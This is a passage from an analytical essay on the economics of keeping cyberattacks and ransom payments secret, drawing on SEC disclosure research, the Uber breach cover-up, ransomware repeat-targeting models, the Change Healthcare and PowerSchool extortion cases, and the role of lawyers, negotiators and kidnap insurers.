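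In the doctoral thesis *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), Bell finds that companies now file soon after discovering an incident, though their first filings are shorter and less specific. Investors react more strongly to these filings than to other breach disclosures, even after allowing for severity. Bell suggests that the filings are more informative, easier to digest, or both. Another possibility is that the SEC rule makes managers disclose some serious attacks they would once have hidden, and that measures of severity don't fully capture how much worse those attacks are.

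These findings come from incidents that companies disclosed, so they do not settle whether firms still benefit from hiding an attack. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) has the same limitation because it uses only filings under Item 1.05. Repeating the 2018 comparison would require data on a good number of attacks that firms hid after December 2023 and outsiders then exposed.

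### The manager's interest and the firm's

Managers decide whether a firm keeps quiet about a breach, and they may gain from silence that hurts the owners. An executive who plans to sell shares next spring wants the price to hold until then, while a pension fund that will own the company for 20 years would rather know that the company's security is bad.

Amir and colleagues found some signs of this. Where top executives held a lot of stock and options relative to their salaries, firms withheld 33 per cent of attacks, compared with 23 per cent where they held less. Executives with large holdings also tended to hide the more severe attacks, but the others showed no such pattern. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found significant trading by insiders before news of withheld attacks came out. Managers traded less when state law clearly required them to report.

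Managers may also have their own records to protect, as at the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2014 a hacker stole data on tens of thousands of its drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating its security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

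In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber by much the same route, using log-in keys they found in its code. Judge McKeown (2025) recounts in *USA v. Sullivan* that they downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They wanted money to delete the data, and Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan's team put the payment through the company's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the break-in as research and omitted that they had taken any data. They signed first under pseudonyms and again under their real names after Uber had identified them.

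Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. His team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the agency, some of which he had made himself. The company also gained from the silence for a time, because the FTC agreed to a settlement without knowing about the second breach.

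Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in the autumn of 2017, had made no such statements. Sullivan told him about the hack but claimed that nobody had downloaded data, and did not mention the sum. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC replaced the settlement with one that imposed more reporting duties. A change of management makes any hidden payment more likely to be exposed, because a new chief executive can blame an old breach on predecessors but shares the guilt by keeping it secret.

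A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, the crime of concealing a known felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). On appeal he argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown rejected this, holding that the hackers needed permission when they got in. Otherwise, she pointed out, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and make the victim rewrite its bounty terms to give them immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

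Neither the obstruction charge nor the misprision charge was for paying the hackers. The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's investigation, and Uber conceded that it had a duty to tell the agency about the breach. Most extorted firms are not under investigation when the demand arrives. But the misprision charge did not depend on an investigation, so executives who disguise a ransom as a fee for services take a personal legal risk even if no regulator is investigating the firm.

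### Lawsuits and sanctions

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Amir and colleagues suggest that firms probably stay silent about attacks to avoid lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. Firms themselves usually give a different reason, that the attack was immaterial.

Such a cost can keep firms silent even when investors know that all of them had a breach. Suppose each of the three firms in the first example would face $15 million in legal costs if it disclosed. The managers of the $100 million firm would still disclose, because doing so would raise its share value by $20 million. But disclosure would raise the $80 million firm's share value by only $10 million, so its managers would keep quiet, and investors would not learn which of the two silent firms was worth more.

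Lawsuits can also punish silence. Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued it for fraudulently concealing a flaw that had exposed users' private data. Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit* (2022) reports that the justices let the case go ahead. Amir and colleagues expect the risk of lawsuits to be greater in high-tech industries, and found that 22 per cent of the disclosing firms were in those industries, against 9 per cent of the withholding firms. This fits the idea that fear of lawsuits encourages disclosure, though they acknowledge that high-tech firms may just be better at finding and fixing breaches. Managers who expect the secret to hold have less reason to disclose, because a firm whose breach is never discovered escapes both kinds of suit.

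Admitting a ransom payment carries a legal risk that admitting a breach does not. US sanctions law forbids American firms to pay anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, which includes members of several ransomware groups. In May 2024 the Treasury added Dmitry Khoroshev, whom it identified as the leader of LockBit. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control can fine a firm even if the firm did not know whom it was paying. Victims can seldom be sure who is behind an attack, because affiliates move between gangs and gangs change their names. A firm that announces a payment may therefore be giving the Treasury evidence that the firm unknowingly broke sanctions law.

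In 2021 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control told ransomware victims that it would treat a prompt and full report to law enforcement as a strong reason for leniency if their payment violated sanctions. That gives a payer some reason to tell the authorities in private, but none to tell investors, customers or the coercer's next target.

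## Whether a known payer becomes an easier target

Victims who fear becoming known as payers have a reason to keep quiet even when no investor or regulator is watching. Whether silence helps depends on what other coercers infer from it and on how many of them already know about the payment.

### A model of repeat targeting

Suppose an attack costs a coercer c in work and risk, and a victim who gives in pays a ransom R. The coercer can't see who would pay, so it attacks only if

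(belief that the target would pay) × R > c

Suppose 30 per cent of targets would pay (p = 0.3), the payment is R = 100, and an attack costs c = 40. Attacking a stranger brings in 30 on average, which is less than the attack costs, so the coercer leaves strangers alone. If the coercer learns that one of them has paid before and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this target will pay again, the expected payment rises to 80 and the coercer attacks.

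Refusers have the opposite interest, because announcing a refusal tells coercers not to bother. Suppose that every victim who refuses says so and every payer keeps quiet, and let a be the share of targets that somebody has already attacked. (The early attacks must come from coercers with lower costs, since one with a cost of 40 leaves strangers alone.) The silent targets then include everyone who would pay, a share p of the total. They also include the would-be refusers whom nobody has attacked yet, a share (1 − p)(1 − a). So the chance that a silent target would pay is

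p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If coercers have attacked one target in ten, this comes to 0.3 / 0.93, or 0.32. An attack on a silent target would bring in 32, which is less than 40, so silence protects the payer. If they have attacked nine in ten, it comes to 0.3 / 0.37, or 0.81, and a silent target looks as promising as a known payer. Silence stops protecting the payer when a, the share of targets attacked, reaches about 0.36. Investors reason in much the same way when they assume the worst of a quiet firm.

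Sometimes everyone can see the attack, as when a hospital turns patients away, and outsiders are unsure only whether the victim paid. The same formula applies, but *a* now stands for the share of attacked refusers who announce their refusal. Once that share exceeds 36 per cent, silence exposes a victim as a payer. A payer may therefore need to hide the attack as well as the payment. Both thresholds assume that past payers will certainly pay again. If only 80 per cent would, the thresholds rise to about 45 and 57 per cent.

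For most companies *a* is probably low. At the estimated annual risk of 1.3 per cent for large Dutch companies, about 12 per cent would suffer an attack in ten years. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites an annual risk of 0.6 per cent for medium ones. Many victims who refuse to pay also stay silent, like the freelancer who restores her files from a backup, and this makes silent payers harder to identify. On these figures, a Dutch company that pays and keeps the attack secret should look like any other company to a coercer that has never dealt with it.

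### What the first coercer already knows

Silence cannot hide the payment from the coercer who received it. That coercer knows how much the victim paid and how quickly, which affects how likely a second payment seems. The coercer may also still have a way into the network or a copy of the data, which would lower the cost of another attempt. If a payment is worth 100, a fresh break-in costs 40 and an email threatening to publish old data costs 1, the email is worth sending whenever the chance of payment exceeds 1 per cent, so even a victim who refused the first time may be worth emailing again.

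Coveware, a firm that helps ransomware victims, warns that a gang that keeps stolen data can demand a second payment at any time, whereas it cannot take back a decryption key once the victim has it (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2020). Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues note in *Ransomware Economics* that criminals may also sell stolen data to others for use in later attacks.

The main restraint on the first coercer is its need for future victims to believe its promises. In one of the Dutch cases in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, a manufacturer paid about €22,000 in 2020 and received only one of the three keys it needed. It persuaded the attacker to hand over the other two for no extra money by stressing how much non-delivery would damage the attacker's reputation. That argument would have been weaker if the attacker had been sure the manufacturer would never tell anyone.

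### What happened to payers in the Dutch records

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues manually reviewed the files on 481 successful attacks on organisations between the start of 2019 and the start of 2023, drawn from police reports and an incident response firm. Their findings on what happened after payment come from this review. They also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts involving 23 ransomware groups to study discounts and decisions to pay.

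Of the 481 victims, 119 paid. At least nine of them (7.6 per cent) then faced a demand for more money. With so few cases, the true rate for similar victims could be about 4 to 14 per cent. Another three never received a key, and eight received one that came late or did not work properly at first.

The nine renewed demands had little to do with the victims' reputation for paying. Typically the attacker claimed that the first payment covered only some of the locked machines, or invented a fee. After one company paid €10,000, the attacker said that this was the price per server, which brought the total to about €1.3 million. The company refused, and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. A manufacturer that had paid about €6,000 immediately faced a demand for another €4,500, paid that too, and got its files back. Most of these victims had no usable backups, so the attacker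 still had something they needed. None of the nine demands concerned stolen data that the attacker had failed to delete.

Seventeen of the 481 victims (3.5 per cent) later suffered another ransomware incident. Two of them had refused to pay and had restored their backups without cleaning their systems, so the infection came back within days. Nobody who paid in the first incident had a second infection within a year. Meurs and colleagues conclude that systematic re-extortion is rare, and that payment probably did not determine who suffered another attack, since some repeat victims had paid the first time and others had not.

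The second conclusion depends on how many of the 17 repeat victims had paid, a number the paper does not give. If payment made no difference, about four should have been payers, because payers made up a quarter of the sample. Eight or ten would suggest that payment attracted attackers. The absence of repeat infections within a year is reassuring but cannot rule out a moderate effect. Even with a full year of records on all 119 payers, zero cases would be compatible with an annual risk of up to about 2.5 per cent, two to four times the ordinary risk for medium and large Dutch companies. If only a third of second attacks appeared in the files, the risk could be as high as 7 per cent.

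The sample also leaves out some of the victims who matter most here, such as those who broke sanctions law by paying and so have good reason to avoid the police. The incident response firm's files help a little, because 21 of its 55 Dutch clients had not reported to the police, according to Meurs and colleagues. But its clients have expert help in closing the security hole that let the attackers in, which many payers lack.

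### Why industry surveys report higher rates

Companies that sell security products or insurance publish much more alarming figures. The best known are in Cybereason's *Ransomware* (2024), CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025) and Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026). The insurer Hiscox asked smaller firms similar questions, and SecurityBrief UK's *Hiscox warns ransomware hits UK SMEs more than once* (2026) reports what happened to those that paid.

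| Source | Who was in the sample | What happened to those who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cybereason | 1,008 security professionals at firms with 500 or more staff, all breached in the past two years | 78% breached again: 36% by the same attacker, 42% by a different one |
| CrowdStrike | 1,100 security leaders | 83% attacked again |
| Proofpoint | 953 security professionals in 12 countries | 37% faced a second demand |
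| Hiscox, from SecurityBrief UK | 5,750 businesses in seven countries | 31% asked for more money; 27% attacked again |
| Meurs and colleagues | 119 payers in Dutch police and incident response files | 7.6% asked for more money; none infected again within a year |

Under-reporting alone cannot explain the gap. Cybereason's figures imply that about 64 per cent of payers suffered another breach within a year. At that rate, about 76 of the 119 Dutch payers would have been breached again, and even if they reported only a third of those breaches, the files should contain about 25.

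The samples differ greatly. Cybereason's respondents had all suffered a recent breach, and 84 per cent of them said their organisation had paid a ransom, compared with 25 per cent of the Dutch victims. People whose firms suffer frequent attacks may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about ransomware.

The questions also differ. A "second demand" can be part of a single incident, as when a gang charges once for the decryption key and again for deleting the stolen data. Proofpoint describes ransomware as "an ongoing negotiation" in a passage quoted in IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals*. "Attacked again" may include failed attempts. Cybereason describes its 78 per cent as breached again in one place and as held to ransom again in another. The second description is hard to reconcile with its other results. If 84 per cent paid and 78 per cent of those were held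 to ransom again, that is 66 per cent of the whole sample, but Cybereason reports in its press release that only 56 per cent had suffered more than one ransomware attack in the past two years. Unless respondents answered inconsistently, some of the repeat breaches must have been something other than ransomware or fallen outside that period.

A high repeat rate among payers shows that paying attracts attackers only if refusers have a lower one. None of the published figures compares the two groups, but some allow a rough check. In CrowdStrike's survey, 78 per cent of all respondents had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year, not far below the 83 per cent of payers that were attacked again. Hiscox's *Cyber Readiness Report 2025* (2025) found that 27 per cent of all small and medium-sized firms had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year, the same as the share of payers that suffered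 another attack. These comparisons are crude, because if the survey counted only the past 12 months, a second attack had less than a full year to happen. But they give little sign that paying greatly raises the risk of another attack. In the *Ransomware Risk Report* from Semperis, another security company, 69 per cent of all respondents, including those that had not paid, said that ransomware gangs had targeted them several times within a year.

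Unrepaired weaknesses could also explain many repeat attacks. According to CrowdStrike, only 38 per cent had fixed the problem that let the attackers in. An unrepaired weakness makes the next attack easier for anyone who finds it, including coercers who have never heard of the payment.

To test whether silence protects payers, a survey would have to compare those whose payment became known with those who kept it secret, and count only attacks by new attackers. None of these surveys did so. Cybereason's survey did distinguish repeat attacks by the same attacker from those by a different one, but victims can seldom be sure who attacked them.

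### Change Healthcare and PowerSchool

The two best-known cases of payers who faced new demands both involved stolen data. In February 2024 the ransomware gang BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, a part of UnitedHealth Group and the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. On 1 March a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to the gang received about $22 million. Two days later an affiliate calling himself Notchy complained on a Russian-language criminal forum that the company had paid but BlackCat had kept his share, and said he still had the data. BlackCat then shut down (Krebs on Security, 2024), so it no longer had to protect a reputation for keeping promises.

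Change Healthcare would neither confirm nor deny the payment. On 8 April a second group, RansomHub, demanded more money for the same data, and it soon began leaking patients' records, according to the U.S. Senate's *Letter to CISA on Change Healthcare ransomware attack* (2024). RansomHub also invited insurers with data in the files to get in touch to prevent a leak, Krebs on Security later reported. UnitedHealth's chief executive first confirmed the payment at a Senate hearing on 1 May, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*. By then criminals had been able to read about the payment on their own forum for two months, so the company's silence had not hidden it from them.

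The stolen data explains RansomHub's demand better than publicity does, although publicity about the $22 million payment may have encouraged the group by showing that the company was able and willing to pay. UnitedHealth told PYMNTS that it had seen no evidence of a new cyberattack. RansomHub claimed to have four terabytes of data, the same amount that Notchy said he had taken, and SecurityWeek attributed the new demand to the unpaid affiliate keeping the data and changing groups. He knew about the payment from the inside, and would have had the same data and the same grievance if it had stayed secret.

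PowerSchool, whose software stores pupils' records for schools in North America, paid an extortionist, but the second round of demands went to organisations that had not paid. In December 2024 someone demanded 30 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $2.85 million, and threatened to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool paid an undisclosed sum and told its customers that it believed the data had been deleted. In May 2025 someone began sending demands to school districts. PowerSchool told CyberScoop that samples of the data matched the data stolen in December (*PowerSchool customers hit by downstream extortion threats*). In a letter to customers, the chief executive, Gulati (2025), acknowledged that there had always been a risk of the criminals keeping the data "despite assurances and evidence".

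North Carolina received a demand to pay 25 bitcoin within 72 hours. It was signed with the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters, but Dissent (2025), in *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, could not confirm who had sent it. Schools in Oregon also received demands. So did several in Alberta, according to the OIPC of Alberta's *Information and Privacy Commissioner comments on emerging developments regarding PowerSchool cybersecurity incident* (2025).

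The sender approached school districts with no record of paying instead of asking PowerSchool for more, which suggests that the earlier payment had not made PowerSchool an attractive target. The sender may have reasoned that districts would worry about the same data, or that PowerSchool would not pay twice. Either way, the sender could make the threat because they had the data, so keeping the first payment secret would not have prevented it.

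The prosecution of a hacker in the case allows a comparison with a victim that has no recorded payment. Matthew Lane, a student in Massachusetts, was sentenced to four years in prison in October 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). Prosecutors do not name his victims, but one closely matches PowerSchool. The other was a telecommunications company that had lost customer data to an unknown intruder in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025) describes how Lane demanded $200,000 for that data in April 2024. The company replied that someone using the same account had told it the previous November not to pay, because several copies were circulating. Lane insisted that his group now had the only copy, and later cut his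 demand to $75,000. When the company still stalled, he suggested to an accomplice that they sell the data and hack another company that would pay.

Lane evidently cared whether a target would pay, as the model assumes. But he approached the telecommunications company because he had its data, and he turned to another target only after it had kept him waiting for three weeks.

### Ransoms for hostages

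Kidnapping is a cleaner test of whether news of a payment attracts coercers, because a kidnapper who releases a hostage has no copy left to sell. But the next victim is usually someone else, so the question is whether a payment endangers other people from the same country or community.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimated increase was 26 to 57 per cent. These estimates are hard to interpret because a wave of kidnappings also gives governments more occasions to make concessions.

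In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) looked instead at which Westerners were kidnapped. They found that citizens of countries that made concessions did not seem to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. Most victims had been in countries with civil wars or weak governments, where kidnappers could easily reach them. The two findings are compatible, because ransoms may persuade more groups to take up kidnapping, and pay for their weapons, even if the kidnappers then seize whichever foreigner they can reach.

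The evidence on families is less systematic. Anja Shortland, an economist who has studied the trade by interviewing insurers and negotiators, argues in *Kidnap* (2019) that a quick and generous payment makes kidnappers think the family has more. Negotiators therefore raise their offers slowly and in shrinking steps, to convince the kidnappers that the money is running out. This protects the family from a further demand by the same kidnappers, who will know about the payment even if the family tells no one else.

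## How coercers, insurers and lawyers keep payments secret

A company that pays a double-extortion ransom is partly buying silence, because the gang promises to keep the company's name and data off the leak site. The gang therefore has its own reason to keep the deal secret, and so do many of the people the company hires for help.

### How gangs sell silence

In November 2019, the Maze group began naming victims who refused to pay, while claiming to delete the data of those who paid, according to Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*. Other gangs copied the method. The demand usually starts in private, with a ransom note that sends the victim to a chat page. If talks stall, the gang puts the victim's name on its leak site, often with a sample of the stolen data and a countdown clock. Victims can expect the gang to remove the listing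 if they pay before the clock runs out and to publish the rest of the data if they refuse.

Paying before the listing appears may hide the whole attack. After that, journalists and security companies have seen the victim's name, so payment can at best keep the data private.

Gangs do not always stick to their deadlines. In January 2023 LockBit demanded $80 million from Royal Mail's international arm, and it later offered a 12.5 per cent discount. ITPro's *LockBit releases entire negotiation history with Royal Mail* reports that two deadlines on the leak site passed without any stolen data appearing. LockBit then published the full transcript of the talks, in which the company had said it could not afford the ransom and had stalled for almost a month. Publishing the transcript embarrassed the company, and LockBit still had the data to sell. Royal Mail does not appear to have paid.

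Showing a victim what the gang has stolen can raise or lower the price. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues describe a Dutch firm that had working backups but paid solely to prevent publication, after the attackers sent a list of files that included customer data. Another firm decided that the files on its list didn't matter and refused to pay, and the attackers published them.

In the same Dutch records, 37.5 per cent of victims paid when data had probably been stolen, compared with 28.9 per cent when it had not. The average demand after negotiation was about €1.8 million with data theft and €135,000 without. Much of the difference in demands may come from the size of the victims, since gangs ask richer firms for more. The figures may understate the difference in payment rates, because the researchers treated data appearing on a leak site as one sign of theft, and that happens mostly to victims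 who don't pay.

Collier and Grunewald (2026) report in *The German Cyber Criminal Überfall* that posts on leak sites rose by almost 50 per cent worldwide in 2025. They suggest that part of the rise may come from fewer victims paying, and that larger firms in North America and Britain use insurance to settle attacks privately.

Some gangs publicize a breach before they demand payment for silence. Victims of Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, an English-speaking group, often learn of a breach when the group names them in a public chat channel, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The group also alerts journalists and regulators, and harasses executives and their families. Some victims reportedly pay to end the harassment as much as to keep the data from spreading. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks the group, advises firms to say only that they won't pay, because talking to the group further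 brings more harassment.

### Why the silence may not last

A gang cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. In one ransom note in the Dutch records, a gang offered a log of the deletion, but a log can't rule out a copy on another machine. LockBit argued in its notes that it had a reason to delete data after payment, because nobody would pay in future if it didn't (The Record), but it still kept some payers' data.

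The person making the promise may not control the data for long. *Inside LockBit* describes a victim who was puzzled to be negotiating with LockBit after an attack by RansomHub, a rival gang. The affiliate explained that he had changed gangs and brought the victim's data with him.

Victims' doubts about whether attackers delete stolen data have also created an opening for fraud. ThaiCERT warned in *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (August 2026) of a group called Ransom Busters, which offers to break into attackers' servers and delete stolen data for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers think the same attackers, or people connected to them, are probably behind the group.

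### A model of repeated blackmail

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a blackmailer who can demand payment repeatedly. He cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to leaving the victim alone if the victim pays. Once he carries out the threat, he cannot use it again. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki work through the algebra.

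Suppose a hacker holds a firm's customer records. Exposure of the records would cost the firm v = $1 million, and the hacker could expose them by selling them for b = $200,000. Each month the firm decides whether to pay, and then the hacker decides whether to sell. Both value a dollar next month at δ = 0.99 of a dollar today.

The firm can safely ignore the hacker if carrying out the threat would cost him money. But here he gains by selling the records, so a single payment achieves nothing, because he takes the money and then sells them. A fixed series of monthly payments fails too. The hacker will sell after the last payment, so the firm won't make it. That gives him no reason to wait after the previous month's payment, so the firm won't make that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the firm pays nothing and the hacker sells at once.

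Payments can work only if neither side knows of a last month. Let p be the monthly payment. Once the hacker has this month's money, he compares $200,000 from a sale with the value of all the later payments, and waits if

δp / (1 − δ) ≥ b

which means that p must be at least about $2,020. (The slides give the minimum as (1 − δ)b, or $2,000, which treats the current payment as one he would lose by selling.) The firm would rather pay for ever than suffer exposure now if

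p / (1 − δ) ≤ v

so p can be at most $10,000. Any monthly payment between those limits can keep the records secret. It is equally possible that each side expects the other to give up on the arrangement, in which case the firm doesn't pay and the hacker sells.

Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, also finds that a blackmailer must be paid a premium to keep the secret rather than take the money and reveal it anyway. In the example, even the smallest payments that work are worth about $202,000 in total, slightly more than the hacker would get from a sale.

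Ransomware gangs usually ask for a single payment, an arrangement that fails in this model. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) reach a similar result in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, where a steady stream of concessions appeases a state that threatens war better than a lump sum. A gang may still honor a one-off deal because it wants other victims to pay, as LockBit argued in its ransom notes.

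A victim who expects another demand should also pay less the first time. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum, 1998) studies corrupt officials who can raise their demands once an entrepreneur has invested. These officials ask for less at the start to avoid scaring entrepreneurs away. Ransomware victims can't avoid the attack by staying out of the market, but they can refuse to pay to have stolen data deleted. Krebs on Security reported in 2020 that Coveware advises its clients never to pay for deletion and to notify the people affected instead.

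### Forbidding disclosure, and threatening it

Many coercers order their victims to tell nobody. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reports that LockBit's notes warned victims not to go to the police, claiming that the police would forbid payment and leave the business to fail. By May 2024 the police held more than 2,500 LockBit decryption keys and were contacting victims to offer help (National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*). A victim who obeyed the note might have paid for a key that the police could supply free.

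Other gangs threaten to report the victim themselves. In November 2023 AlphV, also known as BlackCat, stole files from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders. The gang dated the theft to 7 November, while the company dated the incident to 10 November. On 15 November the gang listed the company on its leak site, and it emerged that the gang had also complained to the SEC. Dissent (2023), in *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach*, published the text of the complaint, which accused the company of missing the four-day deadline for reporting a material cyber incident.

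The complaint had no basis in the new rule, which did not apply until 18 December. Even after that date, the four business days would run from when the company decided an incident was material, rather than from the attack. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence of access to its main platforms and that the disruption was minimal.

AlphV was probably not after a whistleblower's reward, because a claimant must be a named individual and the SEC can reduce an award for someone who took part in the wrongdoing. Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the gang wanted to make refusing to pay riskier by raising the chance of an investigation. But once a complaint is public, the gang can no longer charge that victim for keeping the attack secret, so the complaint may have been more useful as a warning to later victims. The threat is also weak against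 a company that has already told the regulator.

European victims had received similar threats for years. In a note quoted in KELA's *GDPR Gambit*, the SunCrypt gang told victims they could instead pay the government ten times more in fines under the EU's data protection law. LockBit told Royal Mail that the ransom was an eighth of the likely fine. In the summer of 2026, lawyers at Kennedys reported that established gangs had begun sending victims AI-written reports on their legal exposure. The gangs can also send the reports to a victim's customers, according to Paubox's *Ransomware groups now send victims AI-written legal risk reports*.

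Paying the ransom does not cancel a duty to report the breach, although these notes present it as a substitute for the fine. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft told Krebs on Security that it makes no legal difference whether the attackers delete the data, because the company lost it when they took it. To avoid the fine, a company that pays would also have to hide the breach from the regulator. The gang would then know the company had broken the law and could threaten to reveal that, even if the gang had deleted the data.

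### What lawyers and negotiators gain

Companies that discover a breach increasingly call a lawyer first, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). Many of these lawyers market themselves as "breach coaches", and they coordinate the investigators, publicists and others who deal with the attack.

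Part of lawyers' appeal is legal privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from the other side in a lawsuit. A related rule protects documents that lawyers and their helpers prepare for litigation. If the lawyer hires the investigators, these rules may keep their findings from customers or shareholders who sue. The protection is uncertain, and it covers communications and documents, not the underlying facts. A company with a duty to report the breach must still do so.

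Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, connect this promise of confidentiality to the lawyers' dominant role. They interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022 (Kanowit, 2022). Clients have good reason to want protection from lawsuits, but Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest, more cynically, that emphasising confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge. They argue that lawyers who organise the whole response around privilege may leave their clients, and society, less secure in the long run. They propose giving investigations more confidentiality but requiring companies to collect and share the technical evidence.

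Negotiators gain from secrecy because they deal with the same gangs repeatedly, while most clients do so only once. Evan Vougdis of the Australian firm NSB Cyber told Information Age that his company had seen discounts averaging 48.75 per cent off the first demand. In 12 leaked LockBit chats that the site reviewed, discounts ranged from 5 to 70 per cent. A company facing its first demand doesn't know whether half price is a good deal, but it can pay a negotiator who does. If victims published their settlements, that knowledge would be worth less. Gangs might also refuse to deal with a negotiator who named clients, and companies that want discretion would hire someone else.

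That argument rests on incentives, and few outsiders see how negotiators behave in private. The leaked LockBit records contain one alarming exception. *Inside LockBit* describes a victim's negotiator who asked the gang how to join its "business", or even to attack other organisations. The negotiator may have been stalling, but some of the requests came after the client had paid.

### Why insurers want the policy kept secret

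Insurers want to keep ransoms low, and a coercer who knows that a victim is insured has a reason to ask for more. LockBit's affiliates searched stolen files for insurance contracts and told victims that their insurance would cover the demand. In one case the gang raised its demand to $4.5 million after finding that the victim was insured for $5 million, according to Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates*.

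Kidnap insurers, who have dealt with this problem for longer, commonly require the insured to keep the cover secret, and breaking that condition may invalidate the policy. Employers often don't tell insured staff about the cover, since hostages can't reveal what they don't know. The policies reimburse a ransom, so the family or employer has to raise the money first, which makes a negotiator's slow, shrinking offers more convincing.

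In *Held to ransom* (2019), Shortland describes the employer's dilemma of how to bring a kidnapped employee home without encouraging every armed group in the region to target the company again. In *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* (2015), she argues that quick, generous payments raise later ransoms and attract new kidnappers. A family has little reason to care about these effects because they fall on strangers, but an insurer that covers many of those strangers does have a reason.

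For example, suppose a family could free a hostage a month sooner by paying an extra $100,000, but news of the payment would add $10,000 to each of the next 20 ransoms in the area. Later victims would pay an extra $200,000 in total, none of which would fall on the family. An insurer that covered 60 per cent of those victims would bear $120,000 of that, so it would hold out for the lower price. Shortland thinks the Lloyd's insurance market in London plays this role. Its insurers share an interest in keeping ransoms low, and secrecy helps them do so by hiding both the insurer's money and any unusually high payment.

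High ransoms from uninsured victims, or from governments acting for them, make it harder for insurers to keep other demands low (Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance*, 2017). When a ransom runs to several million, people in the trade assume that a government is involved, and the insurer normally withdraws (RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom*). It is hard to say how much secrecy helps to restrain ransoms, because insured families also get expert negotiators who bargain slowly.

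Cyber insurers have not managed to copy this arrangement. Shortland reports in *Insurance as Crime Governance* that experts at a workshop on kidnapping and ransomware agreed that kidnap negotiators' methods could not serve as a model for ransomware cases. Cyber insurers compete hard in a growing market and have not built institutions that put their common interest first. Insurance is also harder to hide from a ransomware gang, which may be able to read the policy in the victim's files, whereas kidnappers have to question the hostage about it.

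### When secrecy protects other people

Secrecy about ransoms can help people who have never dealt with the coercer, because a published high ransom gives the next coercer a reason to ask for more. This is the best defence of insurers' case for secrecy, and it applies better to kidnapping than to ransomware. Kidnappers often belong to small local groups that may know little about what others received. A large ransomware gang has records of its own deals, and affiliates who move between gangs bring knowledge of prices with them. Its victims don't know the going rate, so publishing settlements might help them more than it would help the gang.

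Even in kidnapping, the argument justifies hiding only the size of the ransom and the existence of the policy. It gives a family no reason to hide who the kidnappers were or whether they released the hostage after payment. Likewise, a company could warn others that a gang had attacked it and kept its data, without revealing how much it had paid.

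## What silence does to the coercer's reputation

How much a coercer benefits from a victim's silence depends on what it would lose and gain if people found out. A supplier that extorts one customer wants to hide it from the others because it would lose business if they knew. A ransomware gang gains business from such news, so it runs a leak site to reach as many people as possible.

### How often extortion has to come out

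Suppose a supplier can gain g now by extorting a customer. With probability q the other customers find out, and it later loses business worth L. It values a dollar of later business at δ of a dollar today. It does better to leave the customer alone if

δqL > g

If g = $10 million, L = $50 million and δ = 0.9, exposure would cost the supplier the equivalent of $45 million today. The supplier therefore refrains from coercion only if it expects more than 10/45 of such episodes (about 22 per cent) to become public.

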